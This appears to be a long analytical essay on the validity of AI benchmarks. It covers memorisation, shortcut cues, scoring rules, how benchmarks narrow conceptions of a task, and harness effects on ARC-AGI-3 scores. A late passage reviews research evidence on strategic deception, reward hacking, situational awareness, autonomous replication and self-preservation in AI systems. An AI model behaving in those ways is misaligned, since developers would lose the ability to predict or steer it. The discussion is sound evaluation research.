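Recalling the answer to the problem itself is different, because it doesn't help with the next problem. Chandra and colleagues tried to prevent such recall by using unpublished results and asking contributors not to publish them soon. They can't rule it out, since some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and one solution was published after the experiments ended.

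Answering from memory is acceptable in some benchmarks but not in others. A benchmark on capital cities tests whether a model can recall facts such as Canberra being the capital of Australia. But if the benchmark tests whether a model can find facts in a passage, a model that remembers the answer may get it right without reading the passage.

#### Using statistical cues

A program can identify the language of a text from its common letter combinations without understanding the text. This is a good method because the combinations distinguish languages in new texts too. But a model that labels a pair of sentences a contradiction because the second contains "not" is relying on an accidental pattern in how crowdworkers wrote the items, so it will fail on sentences written for other purposes.

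Some cues work well in the real world but are still objectionable. Suppose a model has to decide whether "she" refers to the nurse or the surgeon, and chooses the nurse because more nurses are women. It may usually be right. Someone who wants the best guesses about a large collection of texts might accept this method, but a hospital that uses the model to summarise records should not, because the mistakes will fall mainly on female surgeons and male nurses.

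A designer therefore has to decide whether a method would keep working in the situations that the score is supposed to describe, which an experiment can show. The designer also has to decide whether the method is acceptable to the people who will use the model or live with its decisions, and that depends on who gets a say.

#### Why the designer must decide beforehand

Suppose a model with web access answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the designer discovers that it found 20 of those answers on a web page about the benchmark. The score is 90% if looking up answers is allowed, 70% if those 20 count as failures, and 87.5% (70 of 80) if the designer removes those questions. All three can be reasonable, but a designer who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose how good the model looks. Developers also can't follow a rule they haven't been told about.

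The designer should have a way to enforce the rule. For the isolated version, Chandra and colleagues disabled internet access, and their automated check of the agents' records found no sign that any had got round the restriction. A rule about what happens inside the model is harder to enforce. The designer can change the items so that a forbidden cue gives the wrong answer, as researchers do when they look for shortcuts. If there is no practical way to detect a forbidden method, the designer should say that a high score doesn't rule out its use.

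A problem can also make the rules about methods unclear by expecting the solver to break one. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution stretches the terms of the question, but kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to bend the rules to make sense of imprecise data. Another physicist could reasonably say that a solver who follows the question as written hasn't made a mistake.

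### How much it matters to each view

Subramonian and colleagues recommend that designers publish the main ways people might dispute the answers and methods. If a benchmark is a measuring instrument, it also needs a definition of what it measures, because the scoring rule has to follow from that definition. For natural language inference, a designer might want to measure whether a model gives the answer most people would give, predicts how readers will divide, or reaches the conclusion a careful reader should reach. A majority label suits the first goal, and a distribution of labels suits the second. The third requires an argument about what careful readers should conclude, however many annotators there are.

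People who want only a ranking can ignore these disputes if resolving them would not change the order of the models. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, the order of the three leading models stayed the same on four of the six benchmarks. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first. The original grader had rejected many correct answers, and its errors evidently did not affect all the models equally.

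On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place to GPT-5.6-Sol. This change is harder to trust because the auditors had removed 18 questions, all chosen from those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Gemini's average number of accepted answers fell by about 12 and GPT-5.6-Sol's by about 7.5. An audit that starts from one model's failures can favour that model even if every correction is sound.

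Disputed labels may also change how models rank, as the invented models A and C show. Designers who follow Hardt's advice to collect only one label per item can't check for this, because detecting a disagreement takes at least two labels. The proof behind the advice concerns unreliable annotators, and a careful annotator who understands the task differently is not unreliable in that sense.

An experiment could show how much disputed labels affect model rankings. Researchers would take inference items with about a hundred labels each, run several dozen models on them, and rank the models once by agreement with the majority label and once by distance from the distribution of annotators' labels. If the two rankings were nearly identical, a designer who only wanted to rank models could keep a single answer key and skip the extra labels. If they differed, the researchers could add the missing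 assumptions to the disputed items, collect new labels and compare the rankings again. If the difference disappeared, badly written questions would have caused it. If it remained, the designer would have to decide whether a good model is one that matches the majority answer or one that predicts how people's answers will divide.

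## Whether a benchmark excludes other conceptions of the task

A designer who scores natural language inference by the majority label has chosen one conception of the task. This does little harm to people who prefer another, as long as they can still get their work funded, published and read. Subramonian and colleagues therefore ask designers whether their benchmark may limit progress to one conception, and whether it allows people to propose others.

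### How a benchmark can come to define a task

A benchmark could crowd out other conceptions in four steps, without anyone intending it:

1. Researchers adopt the benchmark because it is convenient and lets them compare their models with other people's.
2. Reviewers, funders and journalists begin to treat its scores as the sign of progress, so work without a score attracts less money and attention.
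3. Researchers tune their methods to the benchmark and drop methods that don't raise the score.
4. Newcomers learn what the task is from the benchmark.

Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft describe a case like this in *The Benchmark Trap*. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for abusive language, uses an automatic scorer called Perspective API to decide which outputs are toxic. Many researchers adopted the scorer as the standard despite its known biases, and their work now depends on its conception of toxicity and on a service that is about to close.

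#### SQuAD and question answering

Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD had a similar effect on question answering, and say it "arguably radically shifted" practitioners' conception of the task from searching for information to reading comprehension. In the question-answering contests that began in 1999 at the American TREC conferences, systems had to find the answers in a large collection of documents. SQuAD, released in 2016, has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote while looking at passages from Wikipedia, and a model has to pick out the words in the passage that answer each one. The only source Subramonian and colleagues cite for this shift is the paper that introduced SQuAD, which can't be evidence of what happened afterwards.

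The history supports a weaker claim. Researchers were testing computers on reading comprehension before SQuAD. MCTest, a set of simple stories with multiple-choice questions, came out in 2013. Work on search also continued after SQuAD. In 2017 Chen and colleagues removed the passages and had a system search all of Wikipedia for the answers to SQuAD's questions. Two years later Google released Natural Questions, which uses queries that people had typed into its search engine.

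SQuAD probably made reading comprehension more popular, since it had far more human-written questions than earlier tests of that kind. But researchers interested in search used SQuAD's questions to study it, so the benchmark can't have excluded them completely.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues studied which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that people working on the same task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. Datasets introduced by researchers at just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

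This is good evidence of concentration, but it does not show that anyone gave up a conception of a task. Researchers may have chosen the same datasets because they already agreed about the task, or because the alternatives were worse. They can also use one dataset in different ways, as Chen and colleagues did with SQuAD. A record of dataset use also leaves out people who don't use datasets, and they are the most likely to have been excluded.

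In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a 2024 history of AI based on interviews and computational analysis, Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking rewarded predictive accuracy above everything else. In their view, this helped create a monoculture of ever-larger deep learning models and discouraged work on other goals, such as making models explainable or energy-efficient. They also credit benchmarks with giving the field clear signals of progress.

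The study is better evidence of narrowing because it covers researchers' goals as well as the data they used. It still doesn't show how much benchmarks contributed to the narrowing. Deep learning also spread because it worked well, computing became cheaper and companies invested heavily. To separate these causes, we would want to compare AI with a similar field that had the same computers and money but no benchmarks, and there is no obvious candidate.

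### Who gets to define a task

Branford and Kraft are less interested in how narrow the field has become than in who decides what counts as progress. They apply four of the five forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young:

| Form | What it means | How it might arise from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group's work mainly benefits another | Many researchers work to raise scores, but rich companies gain most from the improvements |
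| Marginalisation | People can't take part in useful work | Small laboratories can't afford to compete, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention |
| Powerlessness | People take part but have no say over the terms | Skilled researchers have to pursue scores that others chose, and the public has to take the scores on trust |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's outlook passes for the universal one | A test consisting mostly of Western facts passes for a test of knowledge about the world |

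An earlier study by Kraft and two colleagues supports some of this. They examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. Benchmarks skewed this way give developers little reason to pay for training data about other parts of the world, because it won't raise their scores.

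Branford and Kraft do not think most researchers are doing anything wrong. They say the harm results from many reasonable decisions but is avoidable because the most powerful companies could change how the field evaluates models. They answer the objection that anyone can publish a benchmark by saying that few benchmarks become standards, and that people who propose something different usually have to prove its worth on the established ones first.

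Branford and Kraft's point about who defines tasks is convincing, at least for constructs such as toxicity, where the people who suffer abuse may understand it differently from the people who built the scorer. It is less clear that a well-qualified researcher who dislikes a leaderboard is oppressed. They compare researchers to professional athletes, who have to accept the rules of their sport but aren't completely powerless. They also claim that benchmarks hold back AI research as a whole, but they don't compare this with what would have happened otherwise.

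### The case for a shared conception

Suppose five laboratories each test question answering in their own way, and each reports that its new method raises the score by three points. Nobody can tell which method is best, or whether it would help to combine them. If they all use the same test, a sixth laboratory can start from the best method and try to improve on it. This is how researchers made steady progress on ImageNet.

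A shared benchmark also gets more scrutiny. Researchers found GSM8K's faulty problems, and the grader that rejected "$7.00", because so many of them were using the benchmark. If they had divided their attention among ten benchmarks of school mathematics, they would probably have left more mistakes in each.

Branford and Kraft concede that science will always need some shared standards. They want researchers to test those standards against many points of view and to treat the standards as limited to a particular place and time.

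These arguments justify a common score, but it doesn't have to be the only one. Laboratories can compare their results as long as they all report the common score, and any of them can add a second score based on another conception of the task. A second score takes time and money, though, and reviewers have to be willing to read it. A shared conception therefore does the most harm when reviewers dismiss scores based on any other.

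### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians and AI companies are now having a dispute of this kind. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, presents a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark because they see solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

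The medallists' argument is about validity, although they don't use the word. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until ideally students could learn them from a textbook. If a company rushes to announce a solution and moves on to the next problem, it may not explain its method properly, and others may not do the later work. The number of solved problems will rise, but it will no longer be good evidence that anyone understands more. Better proof checking wouldn't help, because the medallists' main complaint isn't that the proofs are wrong.

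People can learn a lot from a problem they don't solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), another medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. A benchmark that counts solved problems would have given him zero for this attempt, although it led him to discover that repeated differences of successive nth powers always reach the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

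Others share the medallists' view of mathematics. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, had already warned in June that publicity about AI's results could distort the public's idea of a subject whose main goal is to expand human understanding. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

Two critics replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and is too long for any individual to fully absorb. They also routinely use theorems they haven't digested.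 Nguyen adds that mathematics is also valuable for discovering what is true, whether or not we understand it, and that if machines can easily solve celebrated problems, we have learned something about those problems.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they have been too lenient with their own profession. Universities judge young mathematicians by their publications, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan finds it strange for a profession to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

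Nguyen's examples show that mathematicians' standards can change, but not that every change is an improvement. People also wrote and checked the parts of the classification, so somebody understood each part even if nobody understood the whole proof. Doğan's objection is harder to answer. If universities were already rewarding results over understanding, AI companies may have taken their conception of mathematics from the mathematicians' own institutions. That would weaken the claim that the companies' benchmark is displacing a different conception, though the benchmark could still make an old problem worse. The declaration is mostly a warning about what could happen, and it presents no measurements of how understanding has changed.

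A company that wanted to take the medallists' conception seriously could report whether its model had solved each problem and, a year later, whether mathematicians outside the company could explain the proof and use its method on something else. The second result would be slow and expensive to obtain, and Nguyen might object that it ties understanding to what today's mathematicians can follow. But readers could then see whether the model was solving problems with proofs that mathematicians could not explain or methods they could not reuse.

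### Writing the definition down

Writing the definition down separately, as Wallach and colleagues advise, also helps make room for other conceptions of the task, because a critic can revise the definition and write new items to fit it. Many designers skip this step because it is hard work.

In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They express a definition as a set of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is a text that refers to a target group and expresses hate towards it. The first slot lists kinds of group, such as religious minorities, and the second lists kinds of expression, such as slurs and comparisons with animals. Someone who thinks the list of groups is too short can propose an addition.

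The researchers had o3, an OpenAI model, define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy in two ways. In the direct method, the model wrote the definition from a single prompt. In the other, several copies of the model reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticised the definition in turn. For comparison, the researchers put definitions from earlier human-written papers into the same format. One expert rated all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric from 1 to 5, and another did the same for digital empathy. Each spent about 15 hours on the ratings.

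For both concepts, the AI-written definitions scored higher than the human ones on measurability and on how finely they distinguished cases. On clarity, all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored poorly, with a 1 each. For empathy, the direct method scored 4 on clarity, the human definition 2 and the simulated panel 1. Some of the AI's entries were circular, such as one that defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity.

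We shouldn't conclude that the model defines concepts better than people do, because the earlier papers weren't written for this format, only one rater judged each concept, and both raters were co-authors of the study. The researchers also did not test whether the definitions lead to better benchmarks. They recommend using the method to produce first drafts, which seems right, since a flawed draft is easier to criticise than a definition nobody has written down. They warn that simulated experts can't replace real experts or the people affected.

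### Asking the people affected

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether AI-generated pictures show culturally important objects appropriately, and they asked the people affected. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each group discussed two objects.

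The participants considered 10 or 16 images of each object, with spoken descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the public, and why, and then listed what mattered most. The researchers turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image counts as appropriate only if it meets all of them. For example, a picture of a guide cane must show a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which mainly sighted people use.

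The participants had knowledge that was missing from the rubric GPT-4o wrote for a braille notetaker when the researchers asked for one. That rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The participants also had preferences that could not be derived from facts alone. Some notetakers have ordinary keyboards, but the blind participants wanted pictures to show braille keyboards, partly because these draw attention to touch. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, GPT-4o's rubric was much like the participants' own, so workshops may be less necessary for some objects.

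The rubrics agreed with the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is a weak test, because the researchers had used the same judgments to write the rubrics.

They then tried to automate the scoring. A member of the team applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each object, and GPT-4o did the same. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. These figures look good until one compares them with a program that rejects every image:

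| Object | Images the person accepted | GPT-4o's agreement with the person | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

For four of the six objects, the useless program would have agreed with the person more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o judged obvious features well, such as whether a cane was white (98% agreement), but did poorly at judging whether braille dots formed a valid arrangement (39%). A designer who involves a community in the definition but lets a model do the scoring may therefore lose much of what the community contributed.

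Inviting more people to define a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it include more conceptions of the task. Johnson and colleagues left highly contested criteria out of their rubric. For example, they omitted red reflective tape on guide canes because participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with the tape was appropriate. Participants had disagreed about a third of the workshop images. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only what people agree on may reproduce the dominant view within a community.

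### Giving rival definitions their own scores

The researchers could have kept the criterion about red tape and reported two scores, one for people who object to it and one for people who don't. Similarly, a question-answering benchmark could report a model's accuracy when it is given the passage separately from its accuracy when it has to find the passage.

Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and does not rely on a single answer key. Her World Values Benchmark compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in many countries. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. The benchmark shows whose views the model's answers resemble, and readers can judge whether that is good. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so Johnson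 combines the results from several versions of each question.

Separate scores are worth the trouble only if the definitions really differ. Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to check. They label the same texts under two definitions and see how well the first set of labels predicts the second:

recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty left after seeing the first labels) / (original uncertainty)

If a label from the second definition applies to half the texts, our uncertainty about it is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. If knowing the first definition's labels reduces this to 0.6 bits on average, the recoverability is 0.4. Recoverability ranges from 0, when the first set of labels gives no information about the second, to 1, when it determines the second completely.

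The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 between the three definitions of hate-based rhetoric. For empathy, the two AI-written definitions predicted each other's labels with values of 0.28 and 0.32, but every comparison with the human definition gave 0.17 or less. A benchmark built on either AI-written definition would therefore miss most of the distinctions in the human one.

One explanation is the format, since the human definition uses scales to rate empathy and the AI-written ones divide it into types. Another is that the same model wrote both AI definitions. If designers all ask the same few models for a first draft, their definitions may become more alike, which could reduce the debate about definitions that the tool is meant to encourage.

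Developers may also advertise only the score that makes their model look best. The designer can discourage this by always publishing the scores together and limiting how many there are. Two or three definitions that people actually hold are more useful than ten hypothetical ones.

### What would show that a benchmark had excluded a conception

A benchmark can be popular without excluding other conceptions of the task. To show exclusion, researchers would have to show that people were working with another conception before the benchmark appeared, and that this work declined more than it would have done anyway. Suppose the share of question-answering papers that treat the task as search fell from 60% to 30% in the three years after a reading-comprehension benchmark came out. If the share of papers using a comparable conception of a neighbouring task, which had no popular benchmark, fell from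 60% to 50%, the benchmark might account for 20 of the 30 percentage points. The researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new method that suited reading comprehension.

They should also check whether the decline mattered. If models ranked in the same order under both conceptions, someone who only wants a ranking would have lost nothing. For someone who regards a benchmark as a measuring instrument, the loss would depend on whether users mistook reading scores for search scores. Subramonian and colleagues would be concerned even if the rankings matched and nobody misread the scores, because people who understood the task differently would have lost their say in what the field worked on.

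Counting papers on other conceptions of the task will miss some of the benchmark's effect, because the count leaves out papers that people decided not to write. Researchers could also count how often peer reviewers reject work on another conception because it lacks a score on the popular benchmark, and they could ask people who stopped doing such work why they stopped.

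## What a high score can be taken to show

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 school maths problems correctly. People could draw any of these conclusions from its score of 80%, and each claims more than the one above it:

| Conclusion | In this case | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success on these items | The model solved 80% of these problems | A correct answer key, a working grader and a record of the test conditions |
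| Success on similar items | It would solve about 80% of new problems from the same source | Items that are a large enough random sample and that the model hasn't seen |
| Success at the task in other settings | It would solve most of the problems that pupils bring to a tutor | Results from those settings, or evidence that scores predict them |
| Possession of the capability | It can reason mathematically | A definition, items that cover it, and tests that rule out other explanations of the score |
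| General ability | It can reason well about anything | The same evidence for many capabilities, and a reason to think they represent the rest |

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work out what evidence a conclusion needs. The first step is to decide whether the conclusion is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The next step is to compare what the benchmark measured with what the conclusion is about. The wider the gap, the more evidence the conclusion needs.

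If the conclusion is about the same thing the benchmark tests, the designer mainly has to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds under other conditions. If the conclusion is about a different criterion, someone has to show that scores predict it. A conclusion about a construct also needs evidence of construct validity, under whichever of the three accounts the designer accepts.

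Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. They think we could reasonably infer that the model can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but that inferring it reasons like a human expert would be a much bigger step. Even the smaller inference needs checking, since olympiad problems rarely require linear algebra.

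The paper that introduced GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, reports that experts wrote the questions and answered them better than non-experts did. This supports the claim that a high-scoring model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, one would want to know whether GPQA scores predict results on, say, real graduate exams, and the paper gives no evidence on that. A claim about general reasoning would also require some way to separate reasoning from specialised knowledge and memory.

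A benchmark that fails as a test of reasoning can therefore still support a narrower claim. It can also support a practical claim even if people disagree about what it measures. If a school finds that maths scores reliably predict how well models tutor, it can use the scores without deciding whether the models reason. Conversely, a model that reasons well may be a poor tutor because it can't read pupils' handwriting. So the third and fourth conclusions are only loosely in order, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

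### From these items to similar ones

If the 500 problems are independent random draws from a larger collection, we can calculate how far the score is likely to be from the model's success rate on the whole collection:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 percentage points here, on either side of the 80% score. The model would probably solve between 76.5% and 83.5% of the collection. Few benchmark papers report even this interval.

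The calculation understates the margin of error when questions come in groups. Suppose the benchmark has 100 stories with five questions about each, and a model that misreads a story tends to get several of its questions wrong. If answers about the same story have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The 500 questions then give only as much information as about 167 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 6 points.

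More items would narrow the interval but would not support any of the later conclusions. With 50,000 independent problems, the margin would be about a third of a point. But if they were all neatly typed, we would know no more about how the model handles a pupil's garbled question. We also wouldn't know whether it was using a shortcut, because a shortcut that works on 500 of these problems will probably work on 50,000.

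### The same model under different conditions

Even the weakest conclusion depends on how the testers ran the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

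The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes the two versions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

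ARC Prize also varied how much the earlier GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model's score on one benchmark could range from 38.6% to 99.9%, so a report that gave only "the score" would be close to meaningless. More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because those scores had so little room to rise.

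OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra confirm that the harness matters a lot.

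GPT-6 Astra's AGI score belongs to the model and the harness together and can't be credited to either alone. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting only the harness. A harness can't solve a puzzle, and crediting it alone doesn't explain the 62.7% that Astra scored without the adapter.

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores support different claims. The 70.3%, from the standard harness, is better for comparing developers, because their models all worked under the same rules. On that setup, Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead, at 81.2%. The 100% is more useful to a customer who can turn on OpenAI's memory features and wants to know how well the model will then perform. The setup also affects how models compare. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 when each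 uses an adapter.

Which figure better measures the capability depends on whether memory is part of it. ARC Prize lists four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. If that list is complete, a harness that discards a model's reasoning adds an unrelated difficulty, much as GSM8K does by making models do arithmetic without a calculator. But one could also see deciding what to write down as part of coping with an unfamiliar situation, and so prefer the standard harness.

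### Whether scores predict results elsewhere

Commonsense benchmarks test whether models know the ordinary things that people leave unsaid. In HellaSwag, for example, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tests whether scores on four such benchmarks predict how models do on eight other tasks that also need common sense. These include working out what a character wrongly believes (False Beliefs) and judging whether events are physically possible (TRIP). Others concern sarcasm, hints and indirect requests.

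The study tested 23 openly available models from six families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It also tested them on grammar, advanced mathematics and science, to check whether the commonsense scores showed anything beyond how good a model was in general.

Models that ranked highly on the commonsense benchmarks tended to do well on False Beliefs and TRIP, and to some extent at recognising sarcasm. The other tasks had no reliable positive relationship with the commonsense benchmarks, and some of the correlations were negative for a task about what speakers imply. On average, a model moved six places between a commonsense ranking and the ranking on another task. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places per model on average, so the commonsense benchmarks predicted rankings on other tasks not much better than chance.

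Gevers and Daelemans then tried to predict the results of each family of models from those of the other five. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. It is negative for anything worse. These are the figures for the two tasks that they could predict best:

| Task | Using model size and the other benchmarks | Adding commonsense scores |
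|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The gains are large, though for False Beliefs more than a third of the gain only makes up for a very poor starting point. Even with the commonsense scores, predictions for the sarcasm task and for a test of reading emotions were worse than useless. When the researchers controlled for model size, family and general performance, no remaining correlation was statistically significant, but with only 23 models, that doesn't rule out a real relationship.

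The study's most useful finding for designers is that revised versions of the four benchmarks did not predict the other tasks any better than the originals did. Researchers had made these versions by removing bad items or rewording the originals. One revision did worse than the original. Scores on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about pronouns, had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, but this fell to 0.35 for the reworded version, which Gevers and Daelemans had helped to make. Cleaning up a benchmark makes its score a better record of success on those items, but does not guarantee that the score will predict anything else.

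The benchmarks' names were also a poor guide to what they predicted. Overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains, even though Social IQA should predict social tasks better than physical ones, and Physical IQA should do the opposite.

These results probably understate how well the benchmarks predict, because some of the outcomes were noisy. The test of emotions has only 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and no benchmark could predict such a score well. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. More importantly, all eight outcomes are themselves small test sets, so the study can't show whether commonsense scores predict anything that matters to users. For the maths tutor, a proper outcome would be how much the pupils learned.

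### When the capability is dangerous

Some benchmarks test for unwanted capabilities or tendencies in a model. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of this kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, using the framework from *Measurement to Meaning*. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what an AI system does, and they looked at eight properties that could contribute to it.

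Three of the researchers separately rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Mostly cautionary ratings made a property weakly plausible if the study found it, or weakly implausible if the study didn't. The combined verdicts were as follows:

| Property | Verdict | Main problem with the evidence |
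|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Models may be following patterns in artificial prompts, without any goal of deceiving |
| Reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible | It was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Tests can't separate self-knowledge from memorised facts |
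| Autonomous replication (a model copying itself without help) | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | There were few studies, narrow experiments or both |

"Weakly plausible" describes the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its conclusion about situational awareness is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

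That verdict also depends heavily on how strict the raters were. More generous ratings could have changed it to weakly plausible, while stricter ones would have made it highly implausible. It is odd that requiring better evidence would lead to a more confident denial. Presumably stricter raters would discount the two studies that found situational awareness and rely on the one strong study that didn't, but one good study seems too little evidence for such a firm verdict.

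No study received a high rating for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous properties could. For example, researchers can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it copies itself. Requiring a high rating before taking precautions would mean never taking precautions against these properties.

How much evidence to demand depends on whether it would be worse to wrongly conclude that a model has a capability or that it lacks one. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stricter standards for claims that could do more harm if wrong, such as a claim that a model can reason well enough to sort emergency patients. With a dangerous capability, the more harmful mistake is usually to conclude that a model lacks it. A worrying result in an artificial test may therefore justify more tests and more caution even if it is too weak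 to establish the capability.

### "General" benchmarks and their names

In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued against inferring general ability from one capability. They compared influential benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through its oddly chosen rooms until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

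Raji and colleagues argued that a dataset can't stand for vision or language in general, because it is always a limited collection that particular people made for particular reasons. Their main examples were ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). GLUE's designers combined nine existing tasks, four of which are forms of natural language inference. They didn't derive that mixture from an account of what understanding language involves. Raji and colleagues wanted designers to build benchmarks for specific purposes and to use other methods, such as audits and error analyses, to find out what the scores miss.

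Pollsters can describe the opinions of millions by asking a thousand people because they know roughly who the voters are and can draw names at random. A designer of a language understanding benchmark can't draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language.

Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order once the models have had equal preparation. An arbitrary collection of tasks may therefore be good enough to rank models. But the ranking can't show that the top model has general ability, because the best of several limited models would also come first.

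In 2021, researchers usually trained a separate copy of a model for each task in GLUE, whereas a single model now writes software, translates and proves theorems. The case that today's models are general is therefore much stronger, but it rests on their success at many different tasks, not on any one benchmark called "general".

ARC-AGI-3 has an even grander name, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No collection of puzzle games could establish that a model has this ability, and ARC Prize claims only that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this reading, there is a gap if people can solve a game that a model can't, but if the model solves every game, we know only that these games no longer reveal one.

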